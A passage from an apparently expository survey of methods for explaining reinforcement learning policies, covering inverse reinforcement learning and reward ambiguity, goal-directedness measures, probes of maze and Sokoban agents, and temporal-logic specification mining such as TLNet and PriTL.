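The 46 percent is not the share of true statements in an explanation. The predictions depend on what each explanation claims, so an explanation that claims less may be tested on easier predictions. The same language model wrote the answers and derived the predictions from them, and Kim and colleagues did not check whether the explanations helped people predict what the agents do. Their test covers questions about single situations, and nobody has applied it to summaries of whole policies like those of Admoni and colleagues.

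Other recent methods use language models less or not at all. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) produces compact summaries of how teams of agents divide and carry out tasks, and leaves language models to future work. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model only interprets the user's question, and a separate program summarises the recorded data. The researchers then turn the explanations into rules and replace the agent with them. In one environment, the rules performed slightly worse than the agent. Replacing the agent tests whether an explanation contains enough information to do the task, but rules can do the task well without being the ones the agent follows, just as "go to the coin" would have worked as well as "go right" on the original CoinRun levels.

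## Can an agent's goal be worked out from its behaviour?

To work out an agent's goal from its behaviour, an observer has to reason backwards from actions to aims, as people do with one another. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by calculation. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

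### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A policy is optimal under a reward if, in every state, no other action has a higher Q-value than the one it takes. Each of these comparisons limits what the reward could be. Suppose a delivery robot at a depot can drive straight to a customer with one parcel, or go to the warehouse first for a full load. It always goes to the warehouse. If the trip to the warehouse earns nothing and the discount factor is 0.9, the full load must be worth at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much as the single parcel. Values of 5 for the parcel and 10 for the load fit the behaviour, and so do 5 and 6.

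Ng and Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Their algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among rewards. It favours those that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rules heuristics because nothing in the behaviour supports one choice over another.

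Rewards that fit the same behaviour can look very different. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot's parcel is worth 5, its full load is worth 10, and the run ends at the customer. The depot has a potential of 2, the warehouse 20 and the customer 0.

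| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Depot to warehouse | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Warehouse to customer | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the old reward, driving straight to the customer returns 5 and going by the warehouse returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the new one, the returns are 3 and 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7. Both are 2 points lower, which is the potential of the depot, because the robot loses on leaving the warehouse whatever it gained by reaching it. The warehouse route is still better by 4 points, but someone who read only the new reward might conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the warehouse and avoid deliveries.

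Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only kind of reward change guaranteed to do so when nothing else is known about the environment.

### How much a policy reveals

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that the amount of ambiguity left about an agent's goal, even with unlimited data, depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

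An agent that always takes the best action reveals the least about its goal. Its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much, so the reward for any other action could be lower without changing the agent's behaviour. Recorded runs reveal even less than the full policy, because they leave out the states the agent never visits.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than one that always acts optimally, provided it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β sets how reliably it chooses well. The advantage is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state, both under the optimal policy. If a car behind a truck chooses SLOWER 70 percent of the time and LEFT 20 percent, and β is 1, then SLOWER's Q-value is higher than LEFT's by log(0.7/0.2), or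 about 1.25. If β is known, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward function the policy leaves undetermined for a similar kind of agent, which is rewarded for keeping its choices varied. In a grid with 25 squares and four actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 75 independent numbers, since the four action probabilities in each square must add up to 1. For any values an observer assigns to the 25 squares, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

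This ambiguity is harmless to an engineer who only wants a policy for the same environment, because most of the rewards that fit will do. It matters when someone uses the reward to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Suppose a lane change succeeds nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for failure. If staying in lane is worth 0.8, both rewards explain why the car changes lane. On ice, where only half the attempts succeed, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5, so the car should stay in its lane under the first reward but still change lane under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ from those in the original environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value. The proof assumes that the reward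 may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Changing the environment can also narrow the candidates. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is worth something to it, and the distances indicate how much.

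An experimenter who could fully control where every action leads could work out an agent's rewards from relatively few environments. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose one from each pair, which halves the candidates for the best state each round. The same procedure finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between staying in an ordinary state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter finds the ordinary state's value by adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, and one environment can test all the states at once. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1 percent of the range.

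Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh ran tests on mazes of 100 squares in which they could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong about the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the reward, except for a constant added everywhere, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments if the agent's choices vary in the way their theory assumes. The observer can also do this from behaviour in one environment under two different discount factors. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a program can easily check, and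 proved that no weaker condition is enough. They also found cases in which the observer can't recover the reward but can still train an optimal agent for a new environment.

### A goal or a mistake?

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Suppose a second robot always drives straight to the customer with its single parcel, worth 5. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that a full load is worth at most 5.6 to the robot. But if its discount factor is really 0.4, it would drive straight there even with a load worth 10 waiting at the warehouse. The robot may be skipping the warehouse because it puts little value on full loads or because it is too short-sighted to fetch them.

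Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's goal can't be worked out from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed policy. For any policy, any reward can be part of a pair that fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

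A perfect maximiser of a reward R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike in every environment, so testing them in different mazes can't tell them apart. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the agent, but it matters a great deal if a robot is supposed to help someone by pursuing the inferred reward, since it might do the opposite of what the person wants. It also matters if an explanation is meant to distinguish an agent's goal from its mistakes.

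Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that it favours three useless answers:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner just produces this policy.
- The agent gets 1 point for doing whatever it does, and it greedily maximises points.
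- The agent loses 1 point for doing whatever it does, and it greedily minimises points.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three pairs are only a few lines of code longer than the policy. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very little length, so favouring simple pairs doesn't distinguish a reward from its negative.

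A sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify all of the person's biases exactly, including their sizes. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible account is longer as a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. The whole result also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

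They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An observer who adopts some of these assumptions, such as that agents are roughly competent, can rule out the useless answers. A developer who studies a trained policy also knows the specified reward and the training algorithm, so it is reasonable to guess that the policy is competent at something that was rewarded. In CoinRun, however, that guess is consistent with a policy that pursues the coin and with one that pursues the right-hand wall.

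*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the standard models of rationality before an observer draws wrong conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild departures can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Better models of behaviour would reduce this risk, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model will be completely accurate.

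### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

A more modest approach is to propose a goal and measure how much it helps to predict the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

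To calculate it, a program considers agents that pursue the proposed goal with every possible level of success. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that much, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. It then finds which of these policies predicts the observed actions best, and compares that prediction with pure guessing:

MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

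For a run with several decisions, the program adds up the terms. In the researchers' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best predictor is a policy that does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

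A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MEG shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse wants it, which is the same problem as with Armstrong and Mindermann's maximiser and minimiser. MacDermott and colleagues point out that putting a minus sign on the scores of mice that do worse than chance would fix this. Unlike some earlier methods, MEG doesn't change if someone doubles all the rewards, and it is zero for anything the agent can't influence.

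The researchers tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. Policies that acted at random more often scored lower. The researchers then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because many policies can reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score stayed high when the program could search for any goal that fitted the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

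The score depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is much like one of the useless answers above. The score can also be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't think to measure what the agent pursues. It applies only to the situations tested, so on the original CoinRun levels it could not distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one pursuing the wall.

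*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. An agent that stacks blocks badly because it can't measure them well may therefore still get a full score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, since a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. This objection matters less for explanations, because a goal that reliably predicts what a car will do is useful to a passenger even if a different model would predict it equally well.

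### Looking inside a maze-solving network

Some researchers look for goals in the network itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze.

The agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner in about 5,000 mazes. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. It pursued different goals in different mazes, so neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" fully explains its behaviour.

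The researchers looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 11 percent of 200 cases. When the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40 percent. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

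The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 numbers. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. The network therefore probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

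Another edit used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not put the agent off. If the network represented each goal with one simple variable that could be turned up or down, both adding and subtracting should have worked.

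### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays it on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game, but agents of its type solve more puzzles when they have extra time before moving, as if they were planning.

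The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate, and in some puzzles the agent replaced a route that wouldn't work with a longer one.

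To check that these routes guided the agent, the researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers then edited the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

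| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random edit of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels store future moves, and the connections between them extend each route step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it.

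For an agent like this, "it is pushing the box left to get it round the wall to that target" can describe what the network has computed, and a developer can check it before the agent moves. Behaviour alone supports such a statement only after the agent has acted. The probes find the agent's plans, but not the reason it plans to put boxes on targets. Every Sokoban puzzle has the targets that the designers intended, and nobody has run a test equivalent to moving the coin.

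Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Their method requires researchers to guess beforehand what a plan would consist of, which is easier on a board of 64 squares than on a road. For the highway car, a researcher might train a probe to predict which lane the car will be in five seconds later, then edit that prediction and see whether the car changes lane.

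## How is a logical rule fitted to recorded runs of a robot?

Specification mining needs only recordings of the robot, whereas probes need access to the network. A developer supplies a list of predicates, and a program searches for a temporal-logic formula that describes the recorded runs.

### Two sets of runs

Many formulas, such as "the speed is always below 1,000 m/s", are true of every run by the highway car but explain nothing about it. To rule these out, researchers usually give the program positive examples from the policy and negative examples from another source, such as a car that acts at random. The program looks for a formula that the positive runs satisfy and the negative runs violate.

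Some methods start from a template, such as "the engine speed settles below v within τ seconds", and fill in only the numbers. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) describes a method that also finds the structure of the formula. It grows a tree of simple tests, each with one or two temporal operators. At each branch, it adjusts the test's threshold and time window to separate the two sets of runs as well as possible.

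Suppose the data are ten drives by the highway policy and ten by a random driver. The rule "always more than 5 m from the car ahead" holds in nine of the policy's drives and three of the random ones, so this test alone gets four of the twenty wrong. Among the twelve drives that pass it, "at least 28 m/s at some point" holds in all nine of the policy's and in none of the random ones. The program then reads the formula off the path through the tree that leads to the policy's drives:

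G(gap > 5) and F(speed ≥ 28)

This gets one drive in twenty wrong. With enough branches, a tree can classify almost any training data perfectly, but the formula becomes long and partly describes noise. Bombara and Belta therefore prune the tree, using a separate set of runs to decide how far. Their program also picks the best test at each point without looking ahead. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) instead optimises the whole tree for correct classification with as few tests as possible.

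### How TLNet builds a formula

Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, use a neural network called TLNet to find the formula. The network's adjustable numbers are the weights of a wSTL formula, so training the network means adjusting the formula. It always has this form:

0.5 F[task] and 0.5 G[constraint]

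Every explanation therefore consists of one condition that the robot eventually meets and another that it always meets. Inside each pair of brackets, "or" joins predicates into groups and "and" joins the groups. The user fixes each predicate's threshold in advance, and "eventually" and "always" both cover the whole run, so TLNet does not learn distances or time windows, whereas the decision tree can. With eight predicates and their negations, TLNet starts with 256 weights.

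TLNet scales the margin of each predicate to lie between −1 and 1. Ordinary robustness depends on a single predicate at a single moment, which gives training little to work with. For "and" and "always", TLNet therefore uses a soft minimum, which every margin affects:

soft minimum = sum of (w × r × e^(−r/σ)) / sum of (w × e^(−r/σ))

Here r is a margin, w is its weight, and σ controls the softness. The exponential makes low margins count for more, and a predicate with a weight of zero has no effect. The soft maximum, used for "or" and "eventually", replaces −r/σ with r/σ. With equal weights and the researchers' setting of σ = 0.5, margins of 0.5 and −0.5 have a soft minimum of −0.38, fairly close to the true minimum of −0.5.

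The soft minimum can be a poor approximation over a long run. Suppose the rule is "always stay more than 5 m away", and the car's margin is 0.5 at 39 moments and −0.5 at one. The car has broken the rule and the exact robustness is −0.5, but the soft minimum is +0.34, so TLNet would count the rule as satisfied. An "always" in its formulas can therefore mean "nearly always". Yuasa and colleagues found that a smaller σ comes closer to the true minimum but makes training less stable, while a much larger σ can produce nonsensical explanations. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a smooth score that always has the same sign as the exact one, so it does not count a broken rule as satisfied.

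Training raises the formula's score on the policy's runs and lowers it on other runs. This alone would produce a long formula, so TLNet simplifies it in several ways.

Before training, a filter removes predicates that differ little between the two sets. For each predicate, it calculates the shares of runs in each set in which the predicate is always, sometimes and never true. It then compares the two sets of shares using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the shares are identical, and drops the predicate if the similarity is 0.99 or more.

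Two penalties, called regularisers, discourage repeated predicates during training. One grows when a predicate has weight in both the task and the constraint, and the other when a predicate appears in several "or" groups of the same clause.

After training, the program prunes the formula by removing the smallest weight, rescaling the rest and training again. It does this up to 34 times in one of the test environments, but stops early if the task or the constraint has only one weight left. In one test, the formula was 95 percent accurate with pruning and 78 percent accurate without it.

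### Scores for the formula

Several formulas can classify the same runs equally well, so Yuasa and colleagues also score the formulas themselves:

- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of predicates in a clause, averaged over the task and the constraint. A missing clause scores 0.
- Consistency measures whether repeated fits agree. For each clause, it is the share of fits that produced the commonest version, divided by the number of different versions.
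- Strictness is 1 / (P − C + D), where P is the number of predicates that could appear, C the number of "ands" in the clause and D the number of "ors".

If ten fits all produce the same task, and seven produce one constraint while three produce another, consistency is (1 + 0.7/2) / 2 = 0.675. A method that returns the same formula every time still scores only 0.5 if that formula has no constraint. Strictness goes up whenever the program adds a condition with "and", even if the condition is irrelevant. All these scores depend on the formula's shape, so a formula could score well and still confuse readers. Yuasa and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

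### Tests in three simulated environments

In capture the flag, a trained blue agent plays on a grid against a red agent that follows fixed rules. In Fetch Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the navigation task, a robot drives to a goal while another object chases it. The researchers supplied eight or ten predicates in each environment, including some irrelevant to the task.

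For each of seven policies, five of them for capture the flag, they recorded 500 runs of the policy and 500 of a random walk. They fitted the formula to 80 percent of the runs and tested it on the rest, ten times per policy. They compared TLNet with the decision tree and with two other ways of simplifying a weighted formula. NN-TLI removes weights one at a time if accuracy doesn't drop, and STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights. The table gives the lowest and highest average across the seven policies.

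| Method | Accuracy | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLNet | 0.87–0.99 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.27–1.00 | 0.10–0.12 |
| NN-TLI | 0.89–0.97 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.05–0.28 | 0.05–0.11 |
| STONE, three weights | 0.88–0.97 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.08–0.50 | 0.05–0.07 |
| STONE, five weights | 0.88–0.97 | 0.16–0.30 | 0.09–0.53 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Decision tree | 0.89–0.99 | 0.12–0.50 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.04–0.12 |

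The methods were about equally accurate, but their formulas differed greatly. TLNet was the only method whose usual formula described the right task for all seven policies. One of NN-TLI's formulas contained 14 predicates, counting repeats. STONE usually left out the constraint. The decision tree was more consistent than TLNet for four of the seven policies, although its formulas often described the wrong task.

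The accuracy figures are weak evidence for TLNet's constraints. In one version of capture the flag, STONE always returned the single condition "eventually reaches the red flag", which was 94 percent accurate, the same as TLNet's formula with its added constraint. In the navigation task, "eventually reaches the goal" scored 96 percent, and TLNet's formula, which usually added "never hits the chaser", scored 97. A random walk seldom completes the task, so task completion alone separates the two sets of runs. TLNet includes a constraint because the form of its formulas requires one, even where the data hardly support it.

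The published conciseness scores also don't match their definition. In Fetch Push, all ten of TLNet's formulas had one predicate in the task and two in the constraint, which should give (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. The reported score is 0.42, which the definition gives if each clause has one more predicate. This doesn't affect the comparison with NN-TLI and STONE, whose scores appear to be calculated the same way. But some of the decision tree's scores seem to be in the wrong place. Against one opponent, its formula had a single predicate in each clause, the shortest possible, but it scored only 0.12. The claim that TLNet is more concise than the decision tree is therefore doubtful.

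### One reward, several opponents

In capture the flag, the blue agent earned 1 point for capturing the flag and 0.5 for killing its opponent. It lost 1 point for being captured and 0.01 for each step. The researchers trained it against four red opponents with this reward, then against one of them again without the bonus for killing. TLNet's usual task was always "blue eventually reaches the red flag", but the constraint varied:

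| Red opponent | Usual constraint: at every moment, blue is at the red flag or... | Weights | Share of fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the blue flag | red is not at the blue flag | 0.30 / 0.70 | 60% |
| Attacks the blue agent | blue is not next to red | 0.33 / 0.67 | 70% |
| Patrols a boundary | red is not in blue territory | 0.52 / 0.48 | 70% |
| Mixes the first two | red is not at the blue flag | 0.44 / 0.56 | 60% |
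| Goes for the blue flag, no bonus for killing | red is not at the blue flag | 0.31 / 0.69 | 80% |

Quoting the reward would have given the same explanation for the first four agents, without showing that one guards its flag while another keeps away from its opponent.

The last row shows the opposite case, in which the reward changed but the formula hardly did. Yuasa and colleagues argue that the best behaviour is the same with or without the bonus, because blue can protect its flag only by killing an opponent that goes for it. Someone who compared only the two reward functions might have expected an agent without the bonus to kill less often. Yuasa and colleagues conclude that explanations should draw on what agents do, and that the reward function alone is not enough.

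The experiment supports this conclusion for explanations that include the reward formula and leave out the opponent. It doesn't test value estimates, which depend on the opponent because they predict what will happen in the actual game. It also includes no bad reward or wrongly learned goal, since the agents pursued the flag the designers rewarded. Two agents with the same reward formula may still behave differently. Yuasa and colleagues don't report how often the agents killed their opponents with and without the bonus, which would be the most direct check.

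Some of the variation in the formula between opponents may also come from the opponents themselves, because "red is not at the blue flag" depends on where red goes. If red heads for the flag, it will often get there while blue wanders at random, so the condition separates the two sets of runs. If red only patrols, it will seldom get there in either set, so the formula could change even if blue played in exactly the same way. Running a single blue policy against all four opponents would show how much of the change is due to blue.

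Yuasa and colleagues interpret the weights as priorities. The condition that red is not at the blue flag has a weight of 0.70 against the opponent that always goes for the flag and 0.56 against the mixed one, which they take to mean that blue defends more in the first case. The task and the constraint each have a fixed weight of 0.5, so TLNet can give the task more importance only by repeating it inside the constraint, which is why the red flag appears there.

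This interpretation is plausible, but without the weights the two constraints are the same rule, so an ordinary true-or-false check would accept the same runs for both. Each formula also appeared in only six of the ten fits, and the researchers don't report how much the weights varied between fits.

### What the examples leave out

TLNet's formula describes how a policy differs from a random walk. A careful car and a tailgating car both crash less on a highway than a car that acts at random, so the same formula might fit both. To find a rule about tailgating, a developer would need careful drives as the negative examples. Yuasa and colleagues also tried negative runs in which the agent always took the action to which its policy gave the lowest probability. The scores barely changed, but such an agent is about as incompetent as one that acts at random.

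The formula is also limited to the predicates that the developer supplies. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always by the wall. A developer who supplied "at the coin" but not "at the wall" would probably get the formula "eventually at the coin", which separates the trained agent from a random walk very well.

A fitted rule may omit a constraint that the recorded runs seldom tested. In Fetch Push, the researchers expected TLNet to learn the constraint "the gripper never touches the obstacle", but it learned "the gripper is at the block or the block is at the target". They suspect that the gripper touched the obstacle too rarely in the runs for TLNet to learn the expected constraint.

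TLNet's filter would make such omissions likely. Suppose the policy never touches an obstacle and the random walk touches it in 10 percent of runs. The shares for always, sometimes and never are (0, 0, 1) for the policy and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for the random walk, and their cosine similarity is 0.994. The program would therefore discard the predicate before training, although a safety engineer would want to know that the policy never touches the obstacle.

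The decision tree's result casts doubt on this explanation. From the same runs, the tree always produced a single rule, which was right for 99 percent of them. The rule is apparently that the gripper never touches the obstacle, although the paper writes this predicate with its letters reversed. If this reading is correct, nearly all the random runs did touch the obstacle, and TLNet must have missed the rule for some other reason.

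A run can also satisfy a rule without ever triggering it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes an agent that has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. If it ever steps on a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and obey this rule, but one visits both squares and the other never steps on "act". To distinguish them, Bacchiani checks whether a run would still satisfy the rule if visiting "reset" were impossible. If it would, the requirement to visit "reset" made no difference to that run. A developer could apply the same check to a mined formula before presenting it as a reason for what the robot does.

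### Better negative examples

Liu and colleagues generate negative examples that resemble the positive ones. They use an expert's demonstrations to learn both a formula for the task and a policy that imitates the expert. They fit a formula, train a policy to satisfy it, add that policy's runs to the negative examples, and repeat. Each new formula has to exclude behaviour that satisfied the previous one but differed from the expert's.

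In the driving simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk without a clear view of it and has to stop if the car in the next lane stops. Under the first policy, the car obeyed the formula but drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car, which could be dangerous. The original data contained no example of this mistake. After three rounds, the formula included a speed limit for part of the approach.

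A fitted rule can be incomplete even when the negative examples are close. In another test, 300 demonstrations showed a robot going to region A or B and then to region C, always avoiding an obstacle. The final formula described the visits correctly but left out the obstacle, because the visits were enough to distinguish the expert's runs from the rest.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the program choose which runs a teacher labels as acceptable or not. The program keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples so far, then finds a run that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects. The teacher's label for that run eliminates at least one formula.

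In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. One of the remaining formulas would allow two pickups followed by one delivery, so the program shows the teacher that run, and the teacher rejects it. In tests on 36 rules, the program found all of them when it compared all the remaining formulas. On average, it needed fewer than seven labels beyond the ten it started with.

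The teacher in these tests was a simulation that already knew the rule, whereas a person would make mistakes. The method also finds the rule the teacher has in mind, so a developer who wanted to explain a policy with it would need labels for what the policy does, whether or not anyone finds that behaviour acceptable.

### Rules with probabilities

On slippery ice, a good policy sometimes falls into a hole and a bad one sometimes gets across, so a single run can be misleading. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) compare whole policies instead in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. Their program, PriTL, takes sets of good and bad policies and combines each policy with a complete model of the environment. It can then calculate the probability that a policy satisfies a formula, without sampling any runs.

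PriTL tries formulas in order of length, starting with the shortest. For each one, it finds the formula's lowest probability among the good policies and its highest among the bad. If the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between them. It can also join several such formulas with "and" or "or".

The researchers tested it on a frozen lake of 64 squares with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. They trained good policies on the correct task and bad ones on a less demanding task. These are three of their five comparisons:

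| Good policies learned to | Bad policies learned to | Rule that PriTL found |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a and avoid holes | Reach a | Avoids holes, probability above 0.76 |
| Reach a or b by any safe route and visit both | Visit only one, avoiding holes | Visits a, probability above 0.5, and visits b, probability above 0.99 |
| Settle at a for good, avoiding holes | Reach a, avoiding holes | Settles at a for good, probability above 0.49 |

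In the second comparison, the good policies had to visit both campsites safely, and PriTL identified the visits that the bad policies were missing. Its rule for the first comparison doesn't mention reaching a, because both sets of policies did that. The 0.76 is the midpoint between how often the good policies avoided the holes and how often the safest bad policy did. The good policies succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, so the safest bad policy must have avoided the holes only about half the time.

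In another test, the good and bad policies had trained on the same task, but the good ones succeeded more often. One task was to visit a and then b. With ten policies, PriTL found only that the good ones were more likely to visit b. With more policies, it added the visit to a, but never the order. Roy and colleagues call the longer rule more precise, and it does separate the good policies from the bad, but someone who read it as a description of the task would not learn that a comes first.

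PriTL needs a model small enough for these probabilities to be calculated, and a model of a highway with fifty other vehicles would be too large. In return, it searches every formula within set limits on length and nesting. The researchers also used it to compare two versions of a protocol in which two parties, A and B, exchange secrets bit by bit. In the five smallest of seven settings, it found that B was more likely to learn A's secret first in one version than in the other. In the two largest it found no rule, which means that no single formula within the limits separated the versions by more than 0.05. By contrast, if TLNet fails to find an accurate formula, its training may just have gone badly.

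## What is gained by questioning the policy itself?

The formulas that TLNet and the decision tree find depend on the negative examples. Before building TLNet, Yuasa and colleagues tried to do without such examples by using the policy's action probabilities, in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

### The catch-all problem

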